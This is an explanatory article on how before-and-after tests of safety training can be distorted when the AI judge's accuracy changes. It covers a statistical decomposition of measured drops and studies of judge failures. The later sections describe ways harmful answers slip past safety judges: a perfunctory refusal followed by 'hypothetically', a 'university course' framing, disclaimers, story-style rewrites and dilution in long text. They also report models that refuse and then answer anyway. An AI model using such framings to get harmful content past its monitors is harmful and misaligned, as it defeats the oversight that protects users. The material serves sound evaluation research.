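# Measuring the effect of safety training when it also changes the judge's accuracy

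## How a before-and-after test of safety training works

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, such as one for instructions to build a weapon, while still helping with ordinary ones. Developers usually measure its effect with a before-and-after test. They write or borrow a set of harmful requests and put each one to two saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, one from before the training and one from after. Having people read thousands of answers costs too much, so a second AI model, the judge, reads each request with its answer and marks the answer harmful or harmless. Developers then compare the percentage of answers marked harmful at each checkpoint and report the drop as the effect of the training.

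A language model begins as a base model, which has learned to continue text and rarely refuses anything. Safety training then takes a few standard forms. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model example conversations, including harmful requests followed by refusals, and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it produces similar replies. In preference training, they show it two replies to the same request, mark the better one, and adjust the model to make that reply more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a person or another AI model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more common.

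Developers often run all of these in sequence. The makers of OLMo 3, an open model family, released checkpoints from each stage, so researchers can track how the flagged share changes during training. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave twelve of these checkpoints harmful requests from two public collections, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, and used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. On SORRY-Bench, the judge flagged 39.0% of the base model's answers. In the branch that became the Instruct model, it flagged 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training raised the share again, and it was 3.9% at the final checkpoint, after reinforcement learning. These stages teach much besides refusal, so the figures do not isolate the effect of safety training.

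A second experiment by the same group is closer to the ordinary case. The group took VibeThinker-3B, a small open model that its developers had tuned for reasoning, and trained it further for safety. They tested the model before and after this training on 200 harmful requests, half from each collection. Each checkpoint answered every request eight times, for a total of 1,600 answers. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the complete responses and flagged 15.4% from before the training and 9.9% from after it, a fall of 5.5 percentage points (95% interval 3.5 to 7.6).

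Both experiments use the measured harm rate, which is the number of answers the judge flags divided by the total number of answers. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) calls this the "attack success rate" and defines it as an average over a fixed prompt set, with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, scoring each answer one or zero. Judges measure different things. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) uses Llama Guard to judge harmfulness and a Mistral model to judge compliance with the request. SORRY-Bench's creators released the Mistral judge, which they fine-tuned on 2,640 hand-labelled pairs of unsafe prompts and answers. A general-purpose model with a written grading prompt can also serve as the judge. Latif and colleagues warn that absolute rates from different evaluators are not interchangeable, so a careful developer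 uses the same judge model version and grading prompt for both checkpoints.

Other settings also need to stay the same. In *Position*, a critique of safety evaluations, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) ran one automated attack against one Llama model under several reasonable configurations, varying details such as the template that wraps the conversation and the numerical precision of the weights. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. The choice of denominator can also change the result. VibeThinker-3B produced a final answer for only 63.8% of the 1,200 AILuminate requests. Haiku flagged 140 of those answers, which is 18.3% of the answers but only 11.7% of the requests, and a missing answer is not evidence of a refusal.

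Chance also affects the results. When Latif and colleagues compared the original VibeThinker with a version they had trained with a standard reinforcement learning method, using one answer per request, the trained version looked 3.0 points worse in one run and 5.5 points better in another, although the recorded settings matched. They therefore moved to eight answers per request. The size of the prompt set matters too. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 harmful answers to 150 prompts give a 95% interval of 41.7% to 58.3% for the harmful-answer rate.

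Larger tests reduce this kind of uncertainty but don't correct the judge's mistakes. The interval of 3.5 to 7.6 points around the VibeThinker result comes from resampling the prompts and treats every verdict as correct. A judge that misses a third of the harmful answers among 1,600 will miss about a third among 16,000 of the same kind, so the interval will narrow around the wrong number. Latif and colleagues acknowledge that their labels come from models and that no humans validated them.

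### Four outcomes of a verdict

Checking a judge requires expert labels, which are careful human verdicts on individual answers, used as the reference. Experts also make mistakes and disagree. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, treat human evaluation as the ground truth, assuming that a protocol has already settled any disagreements. Most work on the subject needs a similar assumption.

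In this invented example, experts label 1,000 answers from one checkpoint and find 200 harmful. The judge's verdicts on the same answers are as follows.

| | Judge flags | Judge clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: harmful | 160 (true positives) | 40 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Experts: harmless | 40 (false positives) | 760 (true negatives) | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, here 160 of 200, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of harmless answers that it clears, here 760 of 800, or 0.95. The false positive rate is one minus the specificity, or 0.05. "Positive" refers to harm, the thing the judge looks for.

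In this example, the true harm rate is 20%. The measured rate is also 20%, because the judge flags 200 of the 1,000 answers. The two rates match by chance, because the judge misses 40 harmful answers and wrongly flags 40 harmless ones. A measured rate that matches the experts' rate on one set of answers therefore does not show that the judge is accurate, and the errors may not cancel on the next set.

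Overall agreement is also a poor guide. The judge agrees with the experts on 920 of the 1,000 answers, but a judge that cleared everything would agree on 800 while missing every harmful answer. Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, avoids this problem. Here it is 0.75, the gap between the judge's flagging rate on harmful answers (80%) and on harmless ones (5%). A perfect judge has a J of 1, while a judge that clears everything, flags everything or guesses at random has a J of 0. J also determines how much the measured rate changes when the true rate changes, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same.

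Much of the statistical literature on AI judges concerns the grading of correct and incorrect answers, and it counts "correct" as the positive class. Lee and colleagues, for example, use sensitivity for the probability that the judge accepts a correct answer (q₁) and specificity for the probability that it rejects an incorrect one (q₀). If harmless answers correspond to correct ones, the names swap, so q₀ becomes the sensitivity and q₁ the specificity. Their running example is a judge that wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones, so q₀ is 0.7 and q₁ is 0.9. As a judge of harm, it has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9. J is 0.6 either way, because it depends only on the sum of the two. Their raw score is the share of answers that the judge accepts, which corresponds to one minus the measured harm rate.

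### Why a model's comparison with itself looks clean

Comparisons between models from different companies are open to objection because the models differ in training data, size and house style. In one such comparison, OpenAI researchers tested their reasoning model o1 against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, and published both automated and human verdicts. Beyer and colleagues reanalysed the results, estimating the automated counts from a published chart. The automated verdicts gave harm rates of about 12.5% for o1 and about 21.1% for Claude, a highly significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). The human verdicts gave rates of 8% and 10%, a difference that chance could easily produce (p ≈ 0.38). The automated judge overstated harm by 4.5 points for o1 and 11.1 points for Claude, and this difference in overstatement accounted for most of the apparent gap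 between the models.

A before-and-after test compares a model's checkpoints from before and after safety training. Both descend from the same base model and answer the same prompts, and a frozen judge grades their answers with the same grading prompt. Subtracting one score from the other removes the judge's errors if they affect both scores equally.

The judge scores only the text of the answers, so the weights shared by the models before and after training help only as far as they lead to similar answers. But safety training is meant to change the answers, and it can affect how the model refuses, how long it writes and how it words any remaining harmful content.

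A judge's accuracy depends on the answers it receives. Its sensitivity is an average over the harmful answers, and its specificity is an average over the harmless ones. Suppose harmless answers come in two kinds, flat refusals, of which the judge wrongly flags 1%, and cautious replies that discuss the topic without giving dangerous help, of which it wrongly flags 20%. If the old checkpoint produces the two kinds equally often, the false positive rate is 10.5%. If the new checkpoint refuses flatly nine times in ten, the rate is 2.9%. The measured harm rate on these answers has fallen by 7.6 points, though every answer was harmless both before and after training. The opposite shift in the mix would raise the measured rate. Statisticians use the term differential misclassification when a judge's sensitivity or specificity differs between the things being compared, which here are the two checkpoints.

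Beyer and colleagues expect defences, their word for methods that include safety training, to change the judge's accuracy. A defence can move a model's answers well outside the judge's training data, and the judge then makes errors specific to that defence. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* reports an extreme case, in which some fine-tuned checkpoints gave incoherent answers to safety questions and the verdicts on those answers were unreliable. Those checkpoints came from ordinary fine-tuning on material such as instructions and school mathematics, and only a handful of examples were published. They show that the problem can arise but are little evidence of how large it is after safety training.

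Experimental psychologists have long known about a version of this problem. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, Campbell and Stanley list "instrumentation" as a weakness of studies that measure one group, treat it and measure it again. A change in the measuring instrument, or in the people doing the scoring, can look like an effect of the treatment. For example, if a teacher grades essays before and after a course, the teacher's standards may shift in between. Campbell and Stanley's remedy is to shuffle the two batches and grade them without knowing which came first.

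Freezing the judge deals with that kind of drift, but not with a related threat described in the later textbook by Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, in which the treatment itself changes what a measure picks up. Their example is an attitude test on racial prejudice. People who have taken a course may start to see racial jokes as discrimination and so answer the items in a new pattern. Adding up the same items in the same way for everyone, which looks like a safeguard, hides the fact that the total now means something else.

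Beyer and colleagues recommend that whenever someone proposes a new defence, people read perhaps 100 of the resulting answers to see whether the judge still works on them. This would catch a judge that has broken down completely, but the sample is too small to measure subtler problems precisely. If 10% of the new checkpoint's answers are harmful, a random 100 will contain about ten harmful ones, and a judge that catches eight of the ten could have a true sensitivity anywhere from roughly 44% to 97%. Because the 100 answers all come from the new checkpoint, they also don't show how well the judge did on the old one.

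## Splitting a measured drop into real change and judge change

A measured harm rate counts harmful answers that the judge catches and harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The harmful answers it catches make up a share equal to the sensitivity times the true harm rate. The mistakes make up a share equal to the false positive rate times the proportion of harmless answers, which is one minus the true rate. Adding them gives the formula on which everything else here depends:

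> measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Epidemiologists have long used this formula for medical tests. Habibzadeh, Habibzadeh and Yadollahie (2022), in *The apparent prevalence, the true prevalence*, contrast the share of people who test positive with the share who have the disease. In their invented example, 75 people have a disease and 150 do not. The test is positive for 70 of the 75 and 15 of the 150, so 85 of the 225 people (38%) test positive, while 33% have the disease. They count any means of classifying individuals as a test, which would include an AI judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the same formula for judges that mark answers correct or incorrect.

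Collecting the terms that contain the true rate turns the formula into a straight line:

> measured rate = false positive rate + J × true rate

If no answers are harmful, the measured rate equals the judge's false positive rate, and each point of true harm adds J points. If the judge's error rates stay fixed, the measured change is therefore J times the real change. With a J of 0.75, a real 10-point drop appears as a 7.5-point drop.

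The shrinkage can be severe. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares four judges with the majority verdict of human labellers on 596 answers. One is a classifier trained for the task and released with HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The other three are small general-purpose chat models. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 270 of the answers, or 45%, were harmful. They also imply the results in the table below, where the last column applies each J to a hypothetical drop.

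| Judge | Sensitivity | False positive rate | J | Measured rate (true rate 45%) | Measured drop for a real drop of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 53% | 8.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 36% | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 8% | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 3% | 0.5 |

Larger judges may do better than these chat models. Even so, a fixed judge with a positive J gets the direction of a change right, though this is not guaranteed if the judge's error rates differ between the two checkpoints.

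### The running example

Suppose a developer collects a model's answers to 1,000 harmful prompts before and after safety training, one answer per prompt each time. Experts would find 300 harmful answers from the old checkpoint and 200 from the new one, a real drop of 10 percentage points. The judge catches 90% of the old checkpoint's harmful answers but only 60% of the new one's. Its specificity is 0.95 for both checkpoints.

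| | Old checkpoint | New checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 300 | 200 |
| Harmful answers the judge flags | 270 | 120 |
| Harmless answers | 700 | 800 |
| Harmless answers the judge flags | 35 | 40 |
| Total flagged | 305 | 160 |
| Measured harm rate | 30.5% | 16.0% |

The developer measures a drop of 14.5 points, almost 50% larger than the real one. The number of harmful answers that the judge misses has risen from 30 to 80.

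### Deriving the split

Both parts of the measured-rate formula are products of two quantities. Any change in a product splits exactly into two pieces, each equal to the change in one quantity times the average of the other. For example, if a rectangle grows from 3 by 4 to 5 by 6, its area increases by 18, from 12 to 30. The first side grew by 2 while the second averaged 5, which accounts for 10 of the increase. The second side grew by 2 while the first averaged 4, which accounts for the other 8.

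Applying this to sensitivity × true rate gives

> average sensitivity × change in true rate + average true rate × change in sensitivity

and applying it to false positive rate × (1 − true rate) gives

> (1 − average true rate) × change in false positive rate − average false positive rate × change in true rate

The minus sign appears because the harmless share falls by exactly as much as the harmful share rises. Two of the four pieces contain the change in the true rate. Together they multiply it by average sensitivity minus average false positive rate, which is the average J. The result is

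> change in measured rate = average J × change in true rate
> + average true rate × change in sensitivity
> + (1 − average true rate) × change in false positive rate

This is an identity, so the pieces always add up exactly to the measured drop. In the running example, J falls from 0.85 to 0.55, averaging 0.70, and the true rate averages 25%. The real drop of 10 points contributes 0.70 × 10 = 7.0 points. The judge's 30-point loss of sensitivity contributes 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 points, and its false positive rate contributes nothing because it doesn't change. The total is the measured 14.5 points, and slightly more than half of it comes from the change in the judge.

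The real drop is 10 points, but only 7.0 of them show up in the verdicts because the judge's J is below 1. The judge's loss of sensitivity adds 7.5 points of apparent improvement, so the measured drop of 14.5 points overstates the real drop by 4.5.

Using averages is one choice, and others give different splits. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) studies AI judges that grade successive versions of coding agents, and it pairs the old version's J with the new version's true rate. In the running example, that gives 8.5 points of real change and 6.0 of judge change. This treats harm as falling first, while the judge keeps its old accuracy (305 flags to 220), and the judge as losing sensitivity afterward (220 to 160). Reversing the order gives 9.0 points of judge change (305 to 215) followed by 5.5 of real change (215 to 160). The two splits differ by 3.0 points, which is the 30-point loss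 of sensitivity multiplied by the 10-point fall in harm. This interaction can be counted as either real change or judge change, and averaging divides it equally between them.

The averaging comes from demography. The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published the method in 1955 to explain why two populations have different death rates. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) describes how she separated differences in the populations' make-up, such as their ages, from differences in the death rates within each group, weighting the first by the average death rates and the second by the average make-up. Here the two checkpoints are the populations, harmful and harmless answers are the groups, and the judge's flagging rates are the death rates. Kitagawa also had a version that reports the interaction separately. In this example the real drop is 10 points whatever the weights,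 but the judge's share runs from 41% to 62% depending on them, so a developer who says that "half the drop came from the judge" should name the weights.

The judge is frozen, so "judge change" means a change in its average accuracy. Li separates two ways this can happen. The judge may treat the two versions' answers to the same task differently, or it may treat them alike while the new version succeeds on tasks whose solutions are harder to recognise. Both lower the average sensitivity, and the three-part split combines them in one term.

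### No improvement, hidden improvement and a reversal

The measured rate can fall even when the true rate stays the same. Suppose the true rate is 30% at both checkpoints and the judge's sensitivity again falls from 0.90 to 0.60. The judge flags 305 old answers and 215 new ones, so the measured rate drops by 9 points, and the entire drop comes from the sensitivity term.

Judge change can also hide most of a large improvement. Suppose training cuts the true rate from 30% to 5% and sensitivity stays at 0.90, but specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.80. Specificity could fall this way if the new checkpoint gives more cautious replies and fewer flat refusals. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge now flags 45 harmful ones and 190 harmless ones, so the measured rate falls only 7 points, from 30.5% to 23.5%, while the true rate falls 25 points.

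With the same loss of specificity and a smaller real drop, from 30% to 20%, the measured rate rises to 34.0%, and successful training looks harmful. Li's condition for such a reversal is that the judge's part, computed with the new true rate, opposes the real change and is larger than the old J times the size of that change. Here the judge's part is 0.80 × 15 = 12 points, which is more than 0.85 × 10 = 8.5 points.

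The table below shows all four cases in percentage points. A minus sign marks a fall in the measured rate.

| Case | True rate | Measured rate | From real change | From sensitivity | From false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 30% → 20% | 30.5% → 16.0% | −7.0 | −7.5 | 0 |
| No improvement | 30% → 30% | 30.5% → 21.5% | 0 | −9.0 | 0 |
| Hidden improvement | 30% → 5% | 30.5% → 23.5% | −19.4 | 0 | +12.4 |
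| Reversal | 30% → 20% | 30.5% → 34.0% | −7.8 | 0 | +11.3 |

Checking that J has stayed the same does not rule out these problems. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model in a comparison and reporting the difference, but says a difference near zero is necessary but not sufficient for trusting one set of error rates for both. For example, if sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.80 and the false positive rate falls from 0.15 to 0.05, J stays at 0.75. But the judge is now less likely to flag any given response, so the measured rate falls by 10 percentage points whatever the true rate is, as long as it stays constant.

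Antibody surveys show how a measured rate can fall without any real improvement. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers tested blood samples for antibodies to estimate how many people had been infected, but antibodies fade and the tests then miss old infections. *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 seroassay sensitivity* reviews 76 studies of 50 such tests and finds average sensitivities between 26% and 98% six months after infection, depending on the test's design. *Accounting for assay performance when estimating the temporal dynamics in SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence* fits models to repeated US surveys and finds that allowing for fading detection cut the best model's typical error by about 9%. Epidemiologists know that the share of people who have ever been infected hardly falls, so a falling positive rate suggests that the test is missing more infections. Developers can't make the same inference, because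 they are trying to lower the true rate.

### When each kind of error matters most

The effect of a change in the judge on the measured rate depends on how common harm is. If p is the average true rate of harm, a one-point change in the judge's sensitivity moves the measured rate by p points, and a one-point change in its false positive rate moves it by 1 − p points. At an average true rate of 25%, a change in the false positive rate therefore has three times the effect of an equal change in sensitivity. At 2%, it has 49 times the effect, and the two effects are equal only at 50%.

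The same pattern holds for the error at a single checkpoint. False positives push the measured rate up, missed harm pushes it down, and the two cancel at one particular true rate:

> break-even true rate = false positive rate ÷ (false positive rate + 1 − sensitivity)

The judge overstates harm when the true rate is below this break-even rate and understates it when the true rate is above. For the old checkpoint in the running example, the break-even rate is 33%, close to the true 30%, which is why the measured 30.5% looks accurate. For the new checkpoint it is 11%, so a true rate of 20% is measured as 16%. Lee and colleagues derive the equivalent rule for correct answers. Applied to harm, their example judge, with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9, overstates harm below a true rate of 25% and understates it above.

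A very specific test can still produce mostly false alarms if the condition is rare enough. *Combined multiplex panel test results are a poor estimate of disease prevalence* simulates tests for the separate strains of a disease, with a specificity of 99.75% and a sensitivity of 80%. The strains' true shares of the population ranged from zero to 3.8%. For most strains the positive rate was higher than the true rate, because a test with these error rates overestimates any share below about 1.2%.

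Safety training often brings the rate of harmful answers this low. In Latif and colleagues' OLMo 3 experiment, the measured rate on SORRY-Bench ended at 3.9%. If the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and never flags a harmless one, the final true rate is 4.3%. If it still catches 90% but wrongly flags 3% of harmless answers, the final true rate is about 1%. A 3-point difference in specificity therefore changes the estimate of the final rate fourfold, though it would hardly matter at the start of training.

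Sensitivity still matters when harm is rare, at least for developers who report relative reductions. If 4% of answers are harmful at both checkpoints and the judge makes no false positives, halving its sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.45 lowers the measured rate from 3.6% to 1.8%. The drop is under 2 points, but a developer could describe it in a press release as a 50% cut in harmful answers.

### Why verdicts alone cannot settle the matter

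At each checkpoint, the developer observes only the measured rate. That rate depends on three unknowns, the true rate and the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate. Comparing two checkpoints therefore involves two observed numbers and six unknowns.

Even generous assumptions don't close the gap. Suppose the developer in the running example knows everything about the old checkpoint, including its true rate of 30%, and knows that the specificity is still 0.95. Only the new checkpoint's true rate and sensitivity are missing. Rearranging the measured-rate formula gives

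> new true rate = (0.160 − 0.05) ÷ (new sensitivity − 0.05)

and each possible sensitivity fits the same 160 flags with a different amount of real change.

| New sensitivity | New true rate | Real change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 12.9% | drop of 17.1 points |
| 0.60 | 20.0% | drop of 10 points |
| 0.50 | 24.4% | drop of 5.6 points |
| 0.42 | about 30% | none |
| 0.30 | 44.0% | rise of 14 points |

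The top row assumes that the judge is as good on the new answers as on the old ones, and it overstates the real drop by 7 points. The verdicts fit the other rows equally well. Uncertainty about specificity further widens the range of possible drops. If the sensitivity is 0.60 and the false positive rate is known only to be between 0 and 0.10, the real drop could be anywhere from 3.3 to 18 points.

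*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the mathematics for a more formal version of this argument. It calculates the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how precisely data can estimate each unknown, for answers that have a verdict but no human label. All nine entries are products of pairs of the same three numbers, up to a common factor, so the matrix has rank one. Verdicts therefore carry information about only one combination of the three unknowns, the measured rate. Human labels add a second matrix that carries information about each unknown separately.

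Habibzadeh and colleagues use an antibody survey in Andorra to show how little a larger sample helps. In the survey, 6,816 of 70,389 people tested positive, but the test's accuracy figures came from only 48 people with the disease and 48 without. Correcting for the test's errors gives an infection rate of 10.5%. Treating the accuracy figures as exact gives a 95% interval of 10.3% to 10.8%, but allowing for their uncertainty widens it to 8.2% to 12.9%.

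If a developer has credible limits on the judge's accuracy, they can calculate a range for the real drop without new labels. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) makes the general point for medicine that test results determine how common a disease is if the test's accuracy is known, and give only a range if the accuracy is known within limits. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, calculated such ranges for early COVID-19 data, assuming a sensitivity between 0.70 and 0.95 and no false positives. Under those assumptions, if 10% of the people tested are positive, between 10.5% and 14.3% of them are infected. His approach also covers tests with false positives, using the rearranged formula above. In the running example, limits of 0.50 and 0.90 on the new sensitivity put the real drop between 5.6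 and 17.1 points. This range is only as reliable as the limits, and a sensitivity measured on the old checkpoint's answers is weak support for any limit on the new sensitivity.

Published results have the same ambiguity. In Latif and colleagues' VibeThinker test, the measured rate fell from 15.4% to 9.9%. A constant true rate of 15% would produce the same two figures if the judge wrongly flagged 2% of harmless answers both times and its sensitivity fell from 0.91 to 0.55. A constant true rate of 10% would also produce them if sensitivity stayed at 0.90 and the false positive rate fell from 7.1% to 1.0%. Both scenarios require a large change in the judge's accuracy, so a real improvement may well be the likelier explanation. But that conclusion depends on an assumption about how the judge handles the two sets of answers, which the 1,600 verdicts on each checkpoint cannot test.

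## How a new answer style changes the judge's verdict

In the running example, the judge's sensitivity fell from 0.90 on the old checkpoint's answers to 0.60 on the new one's. A change in wording alone can cause part of such a drop. After safety training, a model may open with a refusal, apologise, add warnings or write at a different length, and the judge may react to these features as well as to the content. Researchers test for this by changing an answer's style, keeping its content the same, and checking whether the verdict changes.

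### A refusal sentence before the harmful content

Safety-trained models sometimes decline a request and then answer it anyway. An expert would still mark that answer harmful, because the reader gets the content. If the refusal leads the judge to mark it safe, the judge's sensitivity falls.

In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how often a change in style changes a judge's verdict. They took 600 replies by four older chat models from JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful requests and model answers. An automated classifier had labelled 300 as complying and 300 as refusing. They wrote nine short passages, which they call wrappers, and placed them before or after the replies. Six make a harmful reply sound safer, and three make a refusal sound dangerous. The replies themselves stayed the same byte for byte, so if a correct verdict changes after wrapping,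 the judge has made an error.

Eight judges graded the original and wrapped replies. One was a list of refusal phrases, two were GPT-4o-mini with different grading prompts, three were other general-purpose chat models, and two were guard models, which developers train to filter harmful content. The flip rate is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that change when the wrapper is present. Judges also sometimes give different verdicts on the same text, so the group scored replies three times and recorded how often the verdicts differed. A flip rate means little unless it exceeds this noise floor. The table gives the results for the seven AI judges, in percent.

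| Wrapper | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini, content-only prompt | DeepSeek | Qwen | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On harmful replies* | | | | | | | |
| Refusal, then "hypothetically" | 19.9 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 8.3 | 0.3 |
| "For a university course" | 1.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 12.3 | 0.3 |
| Ethical reflection | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
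| Disclaimer | 2.8 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| Fake safety reasoning | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Closing warning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| *On refusals* | | | | | | | |
| Closing lecture on the dangers | 0.4 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Opening that names weapons and harm | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "Here is the information you asked for" | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
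| *Noise floor* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

Most judges' verdicts barely changed. The largest effect came from a perfunctory refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that request as stated") followed by a line presenting the rest as hypothetical. This opening flipped 58 of GPT-4o-mini's 291 correct "unsafe" verdicts (19.9%, against a noise floor of 0.5%), but only 0.4% of Claude's. Llama Guard 4 was more vulnerable to the claim that the material was for a university course. gpt-oss-safeguard's flip rate never exceeded its noise floor. DeepSeek's noise floor was higher than all of its flip rates, so its results are inconclusive.

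Grading each reply several times doesn't solve the problem. When the group took the majority of three verdicts on each wrapped reply, GPT-4o-mini's flip rate fell only to 18.2%. The effect also depends heavily on which answers are graded. The refusal flipped 39% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts on replies from Vicuna, an open model, but 8% on replies from GPT-4. It flipped 46% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts on disinformation and none of the 17 on malware. So a developer can't assume that a flip rate measured on one model's answers applies to another's.

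Two annotators checked 100 of the flips and confirmed 90 as errors by the judge. The benchmark had mislabelled the other ten as refusals, although they contained harmful material. One annotator was an author, and the other, who was independent, saw only 40 of the 145 items in the check. The judges were small or mid-sized models. The refusal wrapper combines a refusal with the word "hypothetically", so the experiment can't separate their effects.

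The flip rate directly lowers the judge's sensitivity. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers, and after training every harmful answer opens with a refusal. If the judge then misses 19.9% of the harmful answers it would have caught, its sensitivity falls to 0.90 × 0.801, or about 0.72. With a true harm rate of 30% before and after training, the harmful answers it flags fall from 27.0% to 21.6% of all answers, so harm appears about 5 points lower with no real improvement.

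That is close to a worst case. If only one harmful answer in five gained the refusal, the apparent drop would be about 1 point. With Claude's flip rate, it would be about 0.1 points even if every harmful answer gained the refusal.

### Apologies, disclaimers and tone

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 judges on a different task, in which the judge chose the safer of two answers or declared a tie. In one test, the two answers were identical except that one began with an apology and a statement that the chatbot could not respond. A good judge should call these pairs ties, but the apology skewed preferences by up to 98%, with GPT-4 Turbo the most affected. Command R Plus called nearly all of the pairs ties, while the smaller Command R tended to prefer the version without the apology.

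That 98% measures a choice between two answers, so it can't be read as a loss of sensitivity. A judge could prefer the apologetic copy every time and still mark both copies harmful when grading them separately. The effect was also much smaller in a more realistic test, where judges compared answers from two different models. Adding the apology to all of one model's answers changed its win rate by at most 15 points.

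Apologies may have this effect because they usually accompany safe answers. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that if 80% of the safe answers in a human-labelled dataset contain an apology, a judge that has learned only to spot apologies will agree with the humans most of the time. High agreement on such a dataset therefore doesn't show that the judge would recognise a harmful answer that starts with "I'm sorry".

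Disclaimers have a smaller effect, and they can make judges either more lenient or stricter. Across the five wrappers that only add commentary, Zhou and colleagues found average flip rates of 2.1% for GPT-4o-mini, 1.7% for Llama Guard 4, and 0.6% or less for the other AI judges. When replies ended with a warning that the information was dangerous, Llama Guard 4 flagged 16 harmful replies that it had previously missed, and none of its verdicts changed in the other direction. One plausible reason is that the warning itself describes the content as harmful.

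*INSEP* (2026), a paper on protecting open models from people who try to remove their refusals, gives an example of the more worrying kind of judging error. A model gave step-by-step instructions for stealing a neighbour's Christmas decorations, along with a note to consider the consequences and the law. The AI judge recorded the answer as a refusal.

Changing the tone of a whole answer can affect a judge's verdict more than adding a sentence. In *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewrote 100 answers, half of them harmful, as bullet points, a formal news report or a story. A person who had not seen the original labels then labelled the rewritten answers, and the two sets of labels agreed at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting barely changed the harm. Four safety classifiers judged the original and rewritten answers. Bullet points made little difference.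 The news style doubled the share of harmful answers that the HarmBench classifier missed, from 12% to 24%, and the story style had the largest effects.

| Judge | Missed harm, original | Missed harm, story | False positive rate, original | False positive rate, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
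| Llama Guard 3 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Three of the judges flagged fewer of the harmful answers and fewer of the harmless ones when they were rewritten as stories, and both changes lower the measured rate. At a true harm rate of 30%, the HarmBench classifier's figures imply a measured rate of 41.8% for the original answers and 29.0% for the stories, a drop of almost 13 points with the same content. Llama Guard 3's measured rate would rise by about 5 points. Each group had only 50 answers, so the HarmBench classifier's 24-point rise in missed harm comes from 12 answers. Safety training is also unlikely to make a model answer in stories, so these figures are better evidence that tone can matter than of how much it usually does.

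### Longer and shorter answers

Lengthening an answer without changing its meaning seems to have little effect on the judge's verdict. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did this, win rates moved by less than 2.5 points. The proportion of the answer that is harmful matters more.

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guard models and settings on harmful passages hidden in neutral Wikipedia text, at total lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. On average, the guards caught 76% of the harmful texts at the shortest length and 25% at the longest, while their accuracy on harmless texts hardly changed. When copies of the harmful passage filled the whole text, the catch rate fell much less, from 85% to 68%. So most of the loss comes from dilution by neutral text, and less comes from length itself.

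Few chatbot answers run to 32,000 words, but some guards' detection rates dropped at much shorter lengths. Between 256 and about 1,000 words, Llama Guard 3's rate fell from 66% to 38%, while gpt-oss-safeguard's fell only from 84% to 82%. If safety training surrounds the same harmful steps with several paragraphs of context and caution, a judge like Llama Guard 3 will probably miss more of them. Training that cuts this padding should lead it to miss fewer.

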